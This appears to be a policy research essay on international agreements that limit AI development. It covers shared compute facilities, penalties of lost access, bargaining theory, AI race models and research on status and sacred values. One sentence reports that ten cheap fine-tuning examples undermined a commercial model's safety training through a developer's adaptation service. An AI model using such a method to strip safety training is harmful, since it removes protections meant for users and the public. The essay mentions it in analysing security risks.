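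A joint laboratory may also struggle to keep up with the leading companies. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* estimates that a new public laboratory will be two or three generations behind them unless they pause. CFG was more hopeful, partly because the Chinese company DeepSeek had done so well with relatively few resources. If the lag is close to two or three generations, membership would be poor compensation for a country that had stopped its own programme while the leading companies carried on. Membership would be worth much more under an agreement that stopped those companies too.

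### A facility that only runs approved models

Members could instead own the chips jointly and use them only to run models that others had trained and the members had approved. The Frontier AI Collaborative would work this way if it bought models rather than developing them. Ho and colleagues do not work out the details, so what follows is mostly inference.

This design suits an unequal limit better than joint training does, because members would get everyday use of AI without the means to build a rival model. The facility could have several sites close to its users, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Members would vote on which models to approve, what to charge and which uses to forbid. They could divide computing time by hours or by number of requests, and keep a reserve for emergencies.

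Members would want to adapt the models, which makes security harder. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which ten examples, costing less than $0.20, undermined a commercial model's safety training through the developer's own adaptation service. The facility would therefore have to supervise adaptation closely or forbid it. But one of Ho and colleagues' main reasons for a Collaborative is that commercial models may not suit every society's languages and values.

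With several sites, a single host could do less damage by shutting one down. The companies that supplied the models would have more power, because they could withhold the next version. Their governments might also force them to cut members off, as the US government did with foreign users of Mythos. A permanent licence for weights already delivered would prevent a sudden loss of service, but leave members with an ageing model.

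### A network of national centres

The third design has no central facility. In early 2026 Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy for digital technologies, and Vilas Dhar, who heads a philanthropic foundation, proposed common rules that would let researchers in one country use computing centres in another. In *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*, they compare an engineer in London, who can try a new version of a crop-forecasting model every thirty minutes, with one in Lagos, who may wait days. India has promised to offer 38,000 AI chips at subsidised rates, but Gill and Dhar point out that this does little for a researcher in Accra without agreement on access, scheduling and data handling.

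One proposal is modelled on the computing grid that CERN uses to share its data, which links 170 centres in 42 countries and serves more than 12,000 scientists. Each centre would stay where it is. Members would need to vote only on common standards, and each government could presumably decide how much computing time to offer foreigners. Attackers could try to enter through any centre, so the network would be a poor place to keep the most dangerous models. Its scattered chips would also be poorly suited to training them.

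No host could switch off the whole network, and each country would keep its own centre whatever the others did. This protects members well if they keep their promises, but it also means that a well-equipped member would lose little if expelled. Gill and Dhar do not ask members to limit AI development. They want the network to spread AI's economic benefits, and the countries that would gain the most from it have few chips and could pose the least threat.

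### What one member's share would amount to

The calculation that follows is original and illustrative. Its inputs are published figures, but none of the sources does these sums.

Suppose that 50 countries equally share a facility with 100,000 AI processors. The European Union's planned "gigafactories" would be about that size. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026), citing the German research ministry, describes them as data centres with over 100,000 processors each. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the European Commission estimates that each gigafactory will need at least €4–5 billion. That is about €40,000–50,000 per processor. In early 2025, CFG estimated that €400 million would buy and connect about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, which contain two processors each. This gives a similar figure of about €40,000 per processor.

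For comparison, CFG reported that OpenAI and others were then building clusters of more than 100,000 GB200s, each with two processors. The table also conservatively assumes that each processor is only as fast as an H100. Sixteen H100s can perform about 10²² operations in a week.

| | Whole facility | One of 50 equal members |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost to build | €4–5 billion | €80–100 million |
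| Share of a leading company's early-2025 cluster | About 50% | About 1% |
| Operations in a year | About 3 × 10²⁷ | About 6.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Under 3 hours | About 6 days |

So each member would have about a hundredth of the computing power that one company was building for itself nearly two years ago, and the leading companies have presumably built larger clusters since. A member's share would still matter for safety, because in under a week the member could perform 10²⁴ operations, the most the MIRI draft would allow for training a new model. Over a year, it could perform about three times the computation used to train GPT-4, which Belfield puts at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A strict agreement would therefore have to supervise how members used their computing time.

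Members would get much more by combining their shares. If all 50 pooled their time for 100 days, they could train a model with nearly 10²⁷ operations, around 45 times as many as for GPT-4. This is a good reason to train jointly rather than divide up the hours, provided members can agree on one model.

The building cost excludes electricity, staff and the replacement of old chips. CFG's full budget for a laboratory that might one day reach the frontier is €30–35 billion over three years, or €600–700 million for each of 50 equal contributors. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. Few poor countries could pay an equal share. The facility would subsidize poorer members if richer ones paid more and everyone received the same computing time. If time were allocated in proportion to payment, many members would get far fewer than 2,000 processors.

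### Losing access for violations

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposed in April 2026 that countries lose access to shared compute if they break the rules. An international body would monitor AI chips through built-in security features and impose escalating penalties. A country that broke a rule would first have to correct the problem under closer monitoring. If it persisted, it would lose its certification and some of its connections to other approved systems. After serious or repeated violations, other states could impose export controls and shut the country out of what Gomes calls "governed compute pools". He doesn't say who would own these pools, where they would be, or how members would divide their capacity.

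The initial rules would not limit what a country could train, but a country that hid what it was doing would risk losing access. Chips would keep a signed record of training runs above a certain size, the most capable models would run only on registered installations, and the chips would report at regular intervals. A chip that missed a report would lose some of its abilities but keep running. Members could agree to stricter rules later.

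Gomes proposes that chips obey an order to slow down or stop only if several parties have signed it, so that no single government or company could shut them down arbitrarily. Regional organisations such as the African Union would check compliance, and the rules would expire unless members renewed them. Requiring several signatures would prevent a rival from shutting down members' chips remotely, though a host could still cut the power. A violator with enough allies among the signatories could also escape punishment.

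A more basic weakness is that the penalty would hurt some countries much more than others. In the example above, a country with no chips of its own would lose almost all its computing power if the others expelled it, whereas one with 100,000 processors of its own would lose access to only 2,000 more. The threat would be weakest against the countries most able to train a dangerous model, so an agreement would need other penalties for them.

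### What exists or has funding

EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and participating states, already runs shared supercomputers. Mittelstand Cafe reports that in July 2026 it had 12 supercomputers and oversaw 19 smaller "AI factories". *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats EuroHPC as proof that governments can provide public compute on a large scale, although the people who use the machines have little say in running them.

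The gigafactories would be much larger. EuroHPC opened bidding for up to seven on 30 July 2026, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion expected from private investors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Eighteen member states would join EuroHPC in buying computing time from the winning consortia. Most of these governments would therefore be long-term customers, without the ownership that distinguishes a shared facility from an ordinary supplier. One bid, described in TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*, comes close to a network of national centres, with linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden.

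Progress has been slow even among close allies. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's reporting, says that only €1 billion of the promised €5 billion in EU funds is available. According to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, the deadline for the larger sites slipped from 12 November to 3 December and then to 30 December, and the Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in November that member states had asked for more time to arrange financing and contracts (ECO, *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA*, 2026). The chips will still be American (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, 2026), so the US government would have some power over facilities in which it has no vote.

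Outside the EU, the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) brings together partners from several parts of the world to pool compute, data and skilled people. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that it has also been called a "CERN for AI".

None of the reported terms of these projects requires a member to limit its AI development. The gigafactory tender encourages more development, since the smaller sites must triple their capacity in the second phase. In ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, Virkkunen calls computing power on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe".

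## Bargaining theory: when a payment can buy restraint

A government will usually accept a limit on AI only if it expects to do at least as well inside the agreement as outside it. Economists call this a participation condition. Suppose again that Country A may train models of any size and wants to pay Country B to accept a limit. For B to join, the value of its access to AI under the limit (L), plus any transfer (T), minus any loss of standing (S), must be at least the value of unrestricted development (U):

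L + T − S ≥ U

A has a condition of its own. The cost of the transfer to A (C) must be less than the value to A of B's restraint (R):

C < R

An agreement is possible only if some transfer meets both conditions.

Suppose unrestricted development is worth 100 to B, and access under the limit is worth 60. B's restraint is worth 50 to A, net of the cost of supplying access. The transfer is cash, so it costs A what it is worth to B. With no loss of standing, B needs at least 40 and A will pay anything below 50, so they can agree on a transfer of 40.

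| Situation | Average value of access | Loss of standing | Lowest price B accepts | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure access, no loss of standing | 60 | 0 | 40 | Yes |
| 30% chance that A withdraws access | 42 | 0 | 58 | No |
| Secure access, B ranks below A | 60 | 25 | 65 | No |
| Secure access, B has a voting seat | 60 | 5 | 45 | Yes |

The price of 58 assumes that B gets nothing after A cuts it off, cannot restart its own programme, and cares only about its average payoff. Under these assumptions, the deal works only if the chance of withdrawal is below one in six. A cautious government would ask for more than 58.

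The voting seat makes the deal possible without adding to its benefits, because it reduces what B loses. But it also gives B some control over the agreement, which A may dislike. At a price of 45, A gains only 5, so it will refuse the seat if it would lose more than 5 by sharing control. The seat also doesn't make up for unreliable access. With the seat but a 30% chance of withdrawal, B's price would be 63.

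Payment in kind can help where cash fails, because it can be worth more to B than it costs A. If A has idle chips, for example, computing time worth 58 to B might cost A only 30. Handing over model weights, however, could harm A's security by more than the weights are worth to B.

Threats also change the calculation by lowering U. If A and its allies stopped selling chips to B, unrestricted development might be worth only 75, and B would join for a payment of 15. B would then have 75, compared with 100 before the threat. The participation condition therefore predicts whether a government will sign, but does not show that the terms are fair.

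The formula also assumes that a payment can make up for a loss of standing. For some governments no payment may be enough, and the offer may itself offend, which would make S larger as T grows. Rank can also seem impossible to divide, since only one country can rank first. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems. For instance, two countries could take turns in a single council seat if each trusted the other to give it up on time. Taking turns would not help with a permanent rule that A may train large models and B may not.

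### Why governments can miss a deal that would help both

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments fight when war is costly to both sides. If A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A and B c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, both should prefer a settlement to war if it gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. This bargaining range corresponds to the prices between 40 and 50 in the example. Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to settle, and both apply to an AI race, which is also costly and dangerous.

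One reason a deal can fail is that each side has private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that unrestricted development is worth only 90 to B, and a 40% chance that it is worth 100. An offer of 40 will succeed and leave A with a gain of 10. An offer of 30 has a 60% chance of succeeding and leaving A with a gain of 20, so its average gain is 12. A does better on average by offering 30, even though this has a 40% chance of losing a deal that would have helped both countries.

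B can't solve this by telling A the true figure, because it would claim 100 whichever figure was true. In Fearon's model, statements that involve no expense or risk leave the other side's demand unchanged. An action that involves either is more convincing. B's obvious option is to start building a large data centre, but that is what A wants to prevent.

The other reason is the commitment problem, which can arise even when both sides know everything about each other and neither is especially greedy. In one of Fearon's cases, A is growing stronger. It would like to promise B good terms for the future, but no higher authority can make it keep the promise once it has the power to demand more. The most A can do is concede everything today, and that may not be enough. If p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning a war now and later, c is the cost of war to B, and δ (between 0 and 1) is the weight that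 each side gives to the next period compared with this one, B attacks now when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Roughly, B attacks if it expects to lose a lot of power compared with the damage a war would do. It attacks because it fears the peace terms it would otherwise have to accept, even if it doesn't expect A to attack later.

A limit that widens A's lead causes the same kind of shift. After a few years, A could raise the price of access or attach new conditions. The equivalent of attacking now would usually be to refuse the limit and keep racing. But the *LessWrong* post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* claims that commitment problems also add to the risk of an actual pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

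Fearon's example of the Winter War is closer to an agreed limit. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad, because the Finns feared he would use them to press for more. Fearon thinks this may have contributed to a war that neither side wanted. A country that closes its AI programme likewise gives up some of the strength it would need to resist further demands.

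A has a similar problem with B. If A pays the whole 40 on the first day, B can resume development and will then have 140, which is the problem O'Keefe raised about members that leave with their benefits. A therefore bears the risk if it pays early, and B bears it if A pays late.

Fearon describes how a rising state could reassure the other by giving away some of its new strength. In European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. For AI, this would favour Justen's idea of sharing power as well as income, for example through a veto over how A uses its best models. A would accept that only if it wanted the agreement a great deal.

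### Testing the remedies

How to make benefit-sharing credible is still an open question. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists it among the roughly 400 questions in its research agenda. Some theoretical work covers payments over time, but the other calculations here only extend the invented example.

A could deposit 60 in escrow with a neutral third party, which would pay it to B if A withdrew access. B would be protected either way and could accept a transfer of 40. But if the chance of withdrawal stayed at 30%, A would lose 18 of the deposit on average, and the deal would again cost it 58. Escrow therefore works only if the prospect of losing the deposit makes A less likely to withdraw. It would probably restrain a government tempted to cut B off for a small advantage, but not one that believed its own security was at stake. The money also wouldn't replace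 a service that B needed during an emergency.

Paying in stages protects A better than it protects B. If A pays 4 a year for ten years, B can't leave with the whole sum at the start. However, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022, preliminary draft) finds that such agreements can unravel. Suppose B's restraint is worth 7 a year to A for five years, then 3 a year because B has fallen too far behind to be a threat. A will stop paying in the sixth year. B foresees this and plans to resume its programme in the fifth year, while it still has a chance. A foresees that too and plans to stop even earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so they never make the agreement.

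Larger payments in the early years would not clearly solve the problem, because B would then have less to lose by leaving. Stafford and Trager do find cases in which payments last. If discoveries come slowly, A would not stop paying until so far in the future that B prefers to keep collecting.

Paying in stages is more promising if B can also restrain itself in small steps. Fearon reports, from work then in progress, that ceding territory leads to war only if even the smallest feasible transfer sharply changes the military odds. B might close data centres one at a time, with A paying for each. This would help little if a single training run could decide the race.

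Having several suppliers can greatly reduce B's risk of being cut off. If B had two, each sufficient by itself and each with an independent 30% chance of cutting it off, it would lose both only 9% of the time. Its price would fall from 58 to about 45, making the deal possible again. But the suppliers must be independent. Two American companies would not qualify, because the US government could order both to stop, as it ordered Anthropic to exclude foreign users in June 2026. Independent suppliers also make it harder to punish B for breaking the limit, since all of them would have to agree to cut it off.

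B could instead keep a stockpile of chips and model weights. If the stockpile were still worth 40 after a cut-off, B would accept an offer worth 46, which is less than the 50 that B's promise is worth to A. But the stockpile would also help B restart its programme. If that reduced the promise's value to A to 45, there would again be no deal. B would also still depend on A for newer models.

Ratifying the agreement as a treaty could make withdrawal politically harder, though it would give neither side an outside enforcer. Fearon lists alliance treaties and the domestic political penalty for breaking one's word among the ways a government can make its statements credible. In the example, ratification would have to reduce the chance of withdrawal from 30% to below one in six, and the theory doesn't show that it would. A long notice period might help B more than ratification if it gave B enough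 time to rebuild its own programme.

### Models of an AI race

The example assumes that B's restraint is worth 50 to A. Race models give one reason restraint has value: each competitor takes risks to win, and an accident may harm everyone.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then either succeeds or causes a disaster, and a disaster is more likely if the team took fewer precautions. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

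If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and each chooses its best response to the others, the probability of disaster is

1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least as large as en. With μ = 1 and full enmity, three teams have a 67% chance of disaster and two teams have a 50% chance. Persuading one team of the three to drop out therefore has real value to the others. With two teams, halving the enmity eliminates the risk completely.

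Sharing the proceeds should work like reducing enmity, because it narrows the gap between losing and winning and so gives each team less reason to cut corners. Dennis and colleagues make this argument for benefit-sharing. Armstrong and colleagues do not model a payment, but they suggest lowering enmity by building trust, agreeing on common aims, merging projects or sharing technology. Sharing technology could also allow new teams to enter the race. Their model leaves out this danger because it holds capabilities fixed and assumes every team is already racing.

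The model also complicates the case for inspections. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when both teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival has more reason to skimp on safety. But this result is for a race without an agreement, so it leaves out the main benefit of inspections, which is to make a promise of restraint easier to trust.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), another preliminary draft, models two competing states that learn over time. They start at different levels of knowledge, have a chance to move up a level in each period, and choose whether to deploy the technology now or wait. Deploying a more powerful version raises the chances of both winning and disaster, but a state at the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers the loser's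 payoff by e, which is less than 1.

Whether sharing technology makes this race safer depends on the laggard. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning, the laggard waits. Sharing technology can then be harmful, because it can draw the laggard into the race by giving it something worth deploying. A hostile laggard with fairly effective technology will gamble while it is behind, but becomes more careful if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance at less risk. Lower enmity, by contrast, never increases the lowest achievable risk in the model.

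Even sharing safety research can backfire. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version of the technology if the chance of it causing disaster is below about 17%. Above about 20%, both can hold back. A partial improvement in safety could therefore encourage deployment and increase the overall danger. Stafford and colleagues do not conclude that states should withhold safety research, because states in a very hostile race may already be using their most dangerous technology.

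*The IAEA Solution* shows how an agreement might share technology without helping a laggard catch up. The laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side breaks the agreement, the race resumes. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach the decisive breakthrough first. Because the laggard never falls further behind, its threat to resume the race remains credible. This gives the leader a continuing reason to comply, which cash does not always provide.

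Whether a deal is possible depends partly on how far ahead the leader is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the agreement works only if the leader is two discoveries ahead. At one discovery ahead, the laggard prefers to race, and at three or more, the leader doesn't see the laggard as enough of a threat to offer help. A country that is far behind may therefore not get a generous offer, even if it needs one most. In other cases, a distant laggard still gets an agreement because the leader fears accidents from the laggard's research. Stafford and Trager also find that an agreement can sometimes hold even when the leader can't detect secret research, or when the laggard can't tell whether the leader is hiding discoveries.

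The paper mentions hosted access as another possible payment but does not model it. By its reasoning, hosted access would probably work more like cash than like shared technology. The recipient could use the model without learning how to build one, so the recipient's threat to resume the race would weaken every year. This is a serious drawback of hosting, the usual form of AI access.

### What the models cannot show

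Proving that an agreement exists for some values of a model's parameters does not show how likely those values are. Nobody has measured enmity between two governments on a scale from 0 to 1, or the chance that the next discovery will be decisive. Stafford and Trager also don't specify how the parties would measure a unit of research. They suggest that the leader might share everything it had found up to a certain date, but this would be difficult if the discoveries belonged to competing companies.

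The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker, so a change of government or a dispute with a company cannot upset the agreement. In *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard can return to research at full strength as soon as the leader cheats. A real country might have lost its researchers and let its data centres age, which would weaken the threat the agreement depends on.

Stafford and Trager's model stops when one side reaches transformative AI, their term for the decisive breakthrough. After that, the loser suffers a loss in every period and can do nothing about it. The model therefore cannot be used to test a promise to share the proceeds after victory. That promise may be the hardest to enforce, because the winner would have more power to break it than ever before.

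The largest gap in this analysis is its treatment of standing. In the race models, enmity combines every reason a country might have to dislike losing, so the models cannot show how much of it a share of the profits would remove. The example separates standing from income, but only by assuming that B loses 25 from its lower rank and that a voting seat reduces this loss to 5. If the seat reduced the loss only to 15, B's price would be 55 and the deal would fail.

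## Status research and experiments: when a payment offends

The bargaining example put B's loss of standing at 25 and assumed that money could make up for it like any other loss. Political scientists who study how states react to having less status than they want have reasons to doubt this. So do psychologists who have offered people money, in hypothetical deals, for things they consider sacred.

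### How standing differs from goods

B's data centre runs just as fast if its neighbours build their own, but B's rank falls if they overtake it. If A gives B and every other country 10,000 chips each, B gains computing power but its rank stays the same, and larger equal gifts would not change that. Such payments may even draw attention to the ranking, because everyone can see which country pays and which one accepts the limit.

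Rank also depends on what others believe. The political scientist Steven Ward points out in *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers*, a discussion of his work by Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues (2019), that status would cause little conflict if a state could announce its own. Other states have to recognise the claim, often by granting rights that go with it. Ward's *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* therefore links status to rights that some states have and others lack. An unequal limit on AI creates such a right. A transfer could raise B's rank if it changed what others thought of B. The weights of a frontier model might do that, but they are also what A least wants to hand over.

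MacDonald and Parent, in *The Status of Status in World Politics*, criticize the usual definition of status for combining a state's rank with its membership of a group. Rank and membership call for different offers. If B wants to be first, A has to come second. But A can admit B to the group of countries that set the rules without giving up its own place, although membership is worth less when everybody has it. A voting seat is an offer of membership, so it would probably do little for a government that wanted to lead.

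### Why blocked status leads to conflict

Larson and Shevchenko (2010), in *Status Seekers*, explain Chinese and Russian foreign policy since the Cold War with social identity theory, which holds that groups want a distinctive and positive identity. In *Quest for Status*, they describe three ways for a state to pursue one: emulating higher-ranked states, competing with them, or winning recognition for something else, which they call creativity. A country that gave up training frontier models might try creativity, for instance by becoming the leading inspector of other countries' models, but this would help only if those countries admired the role.

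Larson and Shevchenko's policy brief *Prestige Matters* (2010) uses Russia after September 2001 as an example. President Putin shared intelligence with the United States, accepted American bases in Central Asia, and withdrew from Russian bases in Cuba and Vietnam. They think he wanted Russia to be an equal partner, and that the cooperation faded because the Bush administration would not treat it as one. They recommend summits, regular high-level dialogues and shared leadership, and say that trade and investment do not resolve conflicting political goals.

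But several of Russia's grievances were also material. The United States kept a Cold War restriction on Russian trade, invaded Iraq, which had been a Soviet client, and supported revolutions in countries on Russia's borders. It also didn't offer Russia a large payment for accepting these actions, so the case doesn't show that such a payment would have failed.

Jonathan Renshon, another political scientist, studies when leaders worry about status and whom they compare themselves with. A government might tolerate ranking below the United States but not below a neighbour. An AI agreement could then lose more goodwill by favouring one regional rival over another than by giving the United States privileges. *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (Renshon 2015) criticises the evidence in his field. Researchers had found that status concerns and conflict go together, but something else, such as declining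 trust, might cause both. They had also measured status by rough proxies, including the number of foreign diplomats a country receives and its Olympic success.

Ward argues in his 2017 book that rising powers sometimes turn against an international order in which they are doing well because of "status immobility", a belief that others will never grant them the position they deserve. Each foreign refusal weakens the case of domestic moderates, who say that patience and good behaviour will bring recognition. Hardliners then gain in one of three ways: leaders come to agree with them, leaders adopt tougher policies to stay in office, or hardliners replace the leaders.

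Germany before the First World War is one of Ward's main cases. He attributes the council of war that Kaiser Wilhelm II called in December 1912 to the Kaiser's anger at being reminded that Britain would not treat Germany as an equal. Other scholars have attributed it to alarm at Russia's growing strength. Britain did accommodate the claims of the United States in the 1890s, and those two countries stayed at peace.

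Larson and Shevchenko expect a shut-out state to compete harder, but Ward disagrees. He points out that Germany began building battleships and an empire in the 1890s, almost two decades before its elites gave up hope of British recognition. In his view, losing that hope leads a state to reject the rules themselves, partly as a protest. In an AI agreement, Larson and Shevchenko would expect a shut-out state to race to catch up, while Ward would expect that it might walk out or try to discredit the inspectors, even if it had no hope of catching up.

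If Ward is right, an unequal limit with no end date is dangerous for the politicians who sign it. Their opponents can say that the country has accepted second place for good and, if the payment is large, that the government did it for money. Money may still help the moderates who signed if voters can see what it buys, but an end date for the inequality would give them a better reply. This applies mainly to countries that hope to rise, because those are the countries Ward studied. A small state that never expected to train a frontier model has less reason to resent the limit.

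Kanti Bajpai, a reviewer in Wohlforth and colleagues' discussion, notes that the rising powers also wanted territory, military strength and economic rights, so material motives could explain much of what they did. Ward replies that he is explaining particular turning points, not estimating how much of a country's whole foreign policy comes from status. Anne Clunan, another reviewer, thinks Ward overestimates how much other countries' behaviour matters compared with a country's own ideas about its proper role. If she is right, a respectful gesture from A will have less effect than Ward's theory implies. Drawing on British politics during the Boer War, Beaumont (2025) argues in *Rational Illusions* that governments and their opponents produce their own theories of where the country ranks. One party could therefore present an AI agreement as an honour while another presents it as a humiliation.

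### Status complaints as a bargaining tactic

Governments talk constantly about dignity, but a sceptic can doubt that they mean it. On this view, a government that calls an offer insulting is usually asking for a larger one. B might exaggerate its losses to raise its price, and an insult is one of the easiest losses to exaggerate. A can check B's estimate of lost income against B's accounts, but it cannot check how insulted B feels. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) recognise that states have reasons to misrepresent their beliefs about status, and Renshon warns against taking leaders' "cheap talk" at face value.

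This must sometimes be true, but it can't always be, because a bluff about honour works only if the other side thinks some governments really would refuse the money. Leaders who bluff may also become unable to sell a programme at any price, if they tell their citizens for years that it is a matter of national honour and the citizens come to believe it.

Surveys of ordinary people help somewhat to distinguish sincere complaints from tactical ones, because anonymous respondents are not negotiating with anybody. They may still exaggerate for other reasons.

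### Offers to Israelis and Palestinians

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, ran experiments within surveys of 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues they were asked about, but only some rejected any trade, however great the benefit to their people. The researchers call this group moral absolutists. Among the settlers, 46% thought it was never permissible to give up part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54% were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return. About 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

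Each participant read about an imaginary peace deal. A randomly chosen third read the basic version, another third read it with an added benefit, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession from the other side instead.

| Participants | Basic deal (all include two states) | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Palestinians recognise a sacred Jewish right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for past wrongs |
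| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel renounces what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes no refugees | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians renounce the right of return, which they hold sacred |
| Settlers | Israel recognises the right of return as legitimate but takes no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, with no threat of war or terrorism | Palestinians recognise a historic Jewish right to the Land of Israel |
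| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel renounces what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians recognise a Jewish right to Israel, and refugees settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, with no fear of Israeli attack | Israel recognises the right of return as historically legitimate |

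The added benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among students and settlers who were not absolutists, as a bargaining model would predict, but increased both among those who were. Absolutist refugees reacted the same way. In two of the deals the added benefit was a life without war rather than money, so offers of security backfired as well as offers of income. A limit on AI can cause losses of both kinds.

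The symbolic concessions worked much better. They roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust. Among absolutist settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell by about three-quarters. Among the refugees, the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack fell by about half. Ginges and colleagues wrote the concessions so that they would not materially improve the deal. The concessions also did not seem to make participants more confident that the peace would last, although an enemy's renunciation of its claims could have been taken as a sign that it would.

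However, the experiments measured outrage and support for violence, not acceptance of the deal, so a settler could have become less angry while remaining firmly opposed. No participant saw a deal with both a payment and a symbolic concession. An AI agreement would very likely include both, so it would be useful to know whether a payment still offends people once the other side has shown some respect.

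### Offers to Iranians

*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) studied an issue closer to AI. Nuclear technology was recent and had civilian and military uses, and foreign governments wanted to restrict Iran's use of it. The researchers recruited 1,418 Iranians online for an experiment about nuclear energy and 579 for one about nuclear weapons. Participants were first asked how they felt about Iran stopping the programme. In the energy experiment 14% said this should not happen however great the benefits, as did 13% in the weapons experiment. The researchers treated this answer as a sign of a sacred value.

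In the basic deal, Iran would give up the programme and surrender its facilities to the United Nations, and Israel would do the same. Another version added $40 billion for Iran from the UN. A third added a threat of further UN sanctions if Iran refused. Participants rated how much they would approve of the deal and how angry it would make the Iranian people.

For nuclear energy, people with a sacred value approved less of the deal and predicted more anger when it came with money or a threat. The researchers found no significant difference between the reward and the threat, so they combined the two groups, and the published result doesn't isolate the effect of the $40 billion. The evidence on approval is also weak, because its p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The result for anger is firmer, with a p-value of 0.013. Adjusting for how misleading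 participants found the deal did not change the results, which counts against the idea that they simply suspected a trick.

The rewards and threats together did not significantly change the answers of the other 86% either. The money therefore seems to have offended a minority without persuading many of the rest, though the sum may have been too small or the deal too unlikely to persuade them.

The experiment had no separate version with a symbolic concession. Israel's matching sacrifice might have counted as one, but every version included it, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped. The results do suggest that a payment can offend even when the terms are equal.

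For nuclear weapons, neither money nor threats backfired. Dehghani and colleagues connect this with other survey answers, in which participants were more likely to say that Iran needed nuclear energy to be treated with respect than that it needed nuclear weapons, and gave energy more national and religious value. If the same were true of AI, a limit on civilian models might offend more people than a limit on military ones. But the weapons experiment had only 75 people with a sacred value, compared with 193 in the energy experiment, and a direct test of the difference between the experiments was not statistically significant.

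### How well the effect has held up

Dehghani and colleagues cite similar resistance to material trade-offs in studies of Islamic law in Indonesia and the Babri Mosque dispute in India. Their pilot study, *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009), also found signs of sacred values about Iran's nuclear programme, but it did not separate energy from weapons. *Iranian Nukes* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2010) puts the pilot's sample at just 72 young Iranians. Dehghani and colleagues' larger 2010 study repeated the finding for energy but not for weapons.

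Much of this work comes from overlapping teams. Atran, Ginges and Medin worked on both the Israeli-Palestinian experiments and the larger Iranian study. *What Sustains Wars*, a later work from the same research programme, argues that trying to buy off committed fighters could well backfire, but acknowledges that groups also calculate a good deal in the ordinary way.

Other researchers had already found that people compromise on sacred values more easily than they claim. In laboratory experiments, mostly with North American students, participants reacted angrily to offers for something sacred but adjusted their commitments fairly readily, which led some psychologists to call such values "pseudosacred". Ginges and colleagues answer that those students were considering unrealistic trades, whereas settlers and refugees were considering their own homes. That is a fair reply, but the deals offered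 to settlers and refugees were also hypothetical, so no one had to turn down real money.

*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* offers more hopeful evidence from the same conflict. Representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians valued different elements of a settlement, and both groups preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to the status quo. The popular deals offered practical benefits such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases, along with access to holy sites and recognition of Israel as the Jewish people's nation state. These results are compatible with the backfire effect, because the study did not add money to a deal that people found offensive, and a group's average can hide a furious minority. But they suggest that negotiators can often find a package that most people on both sides prefer, even when a conflict involves many sacred claims.

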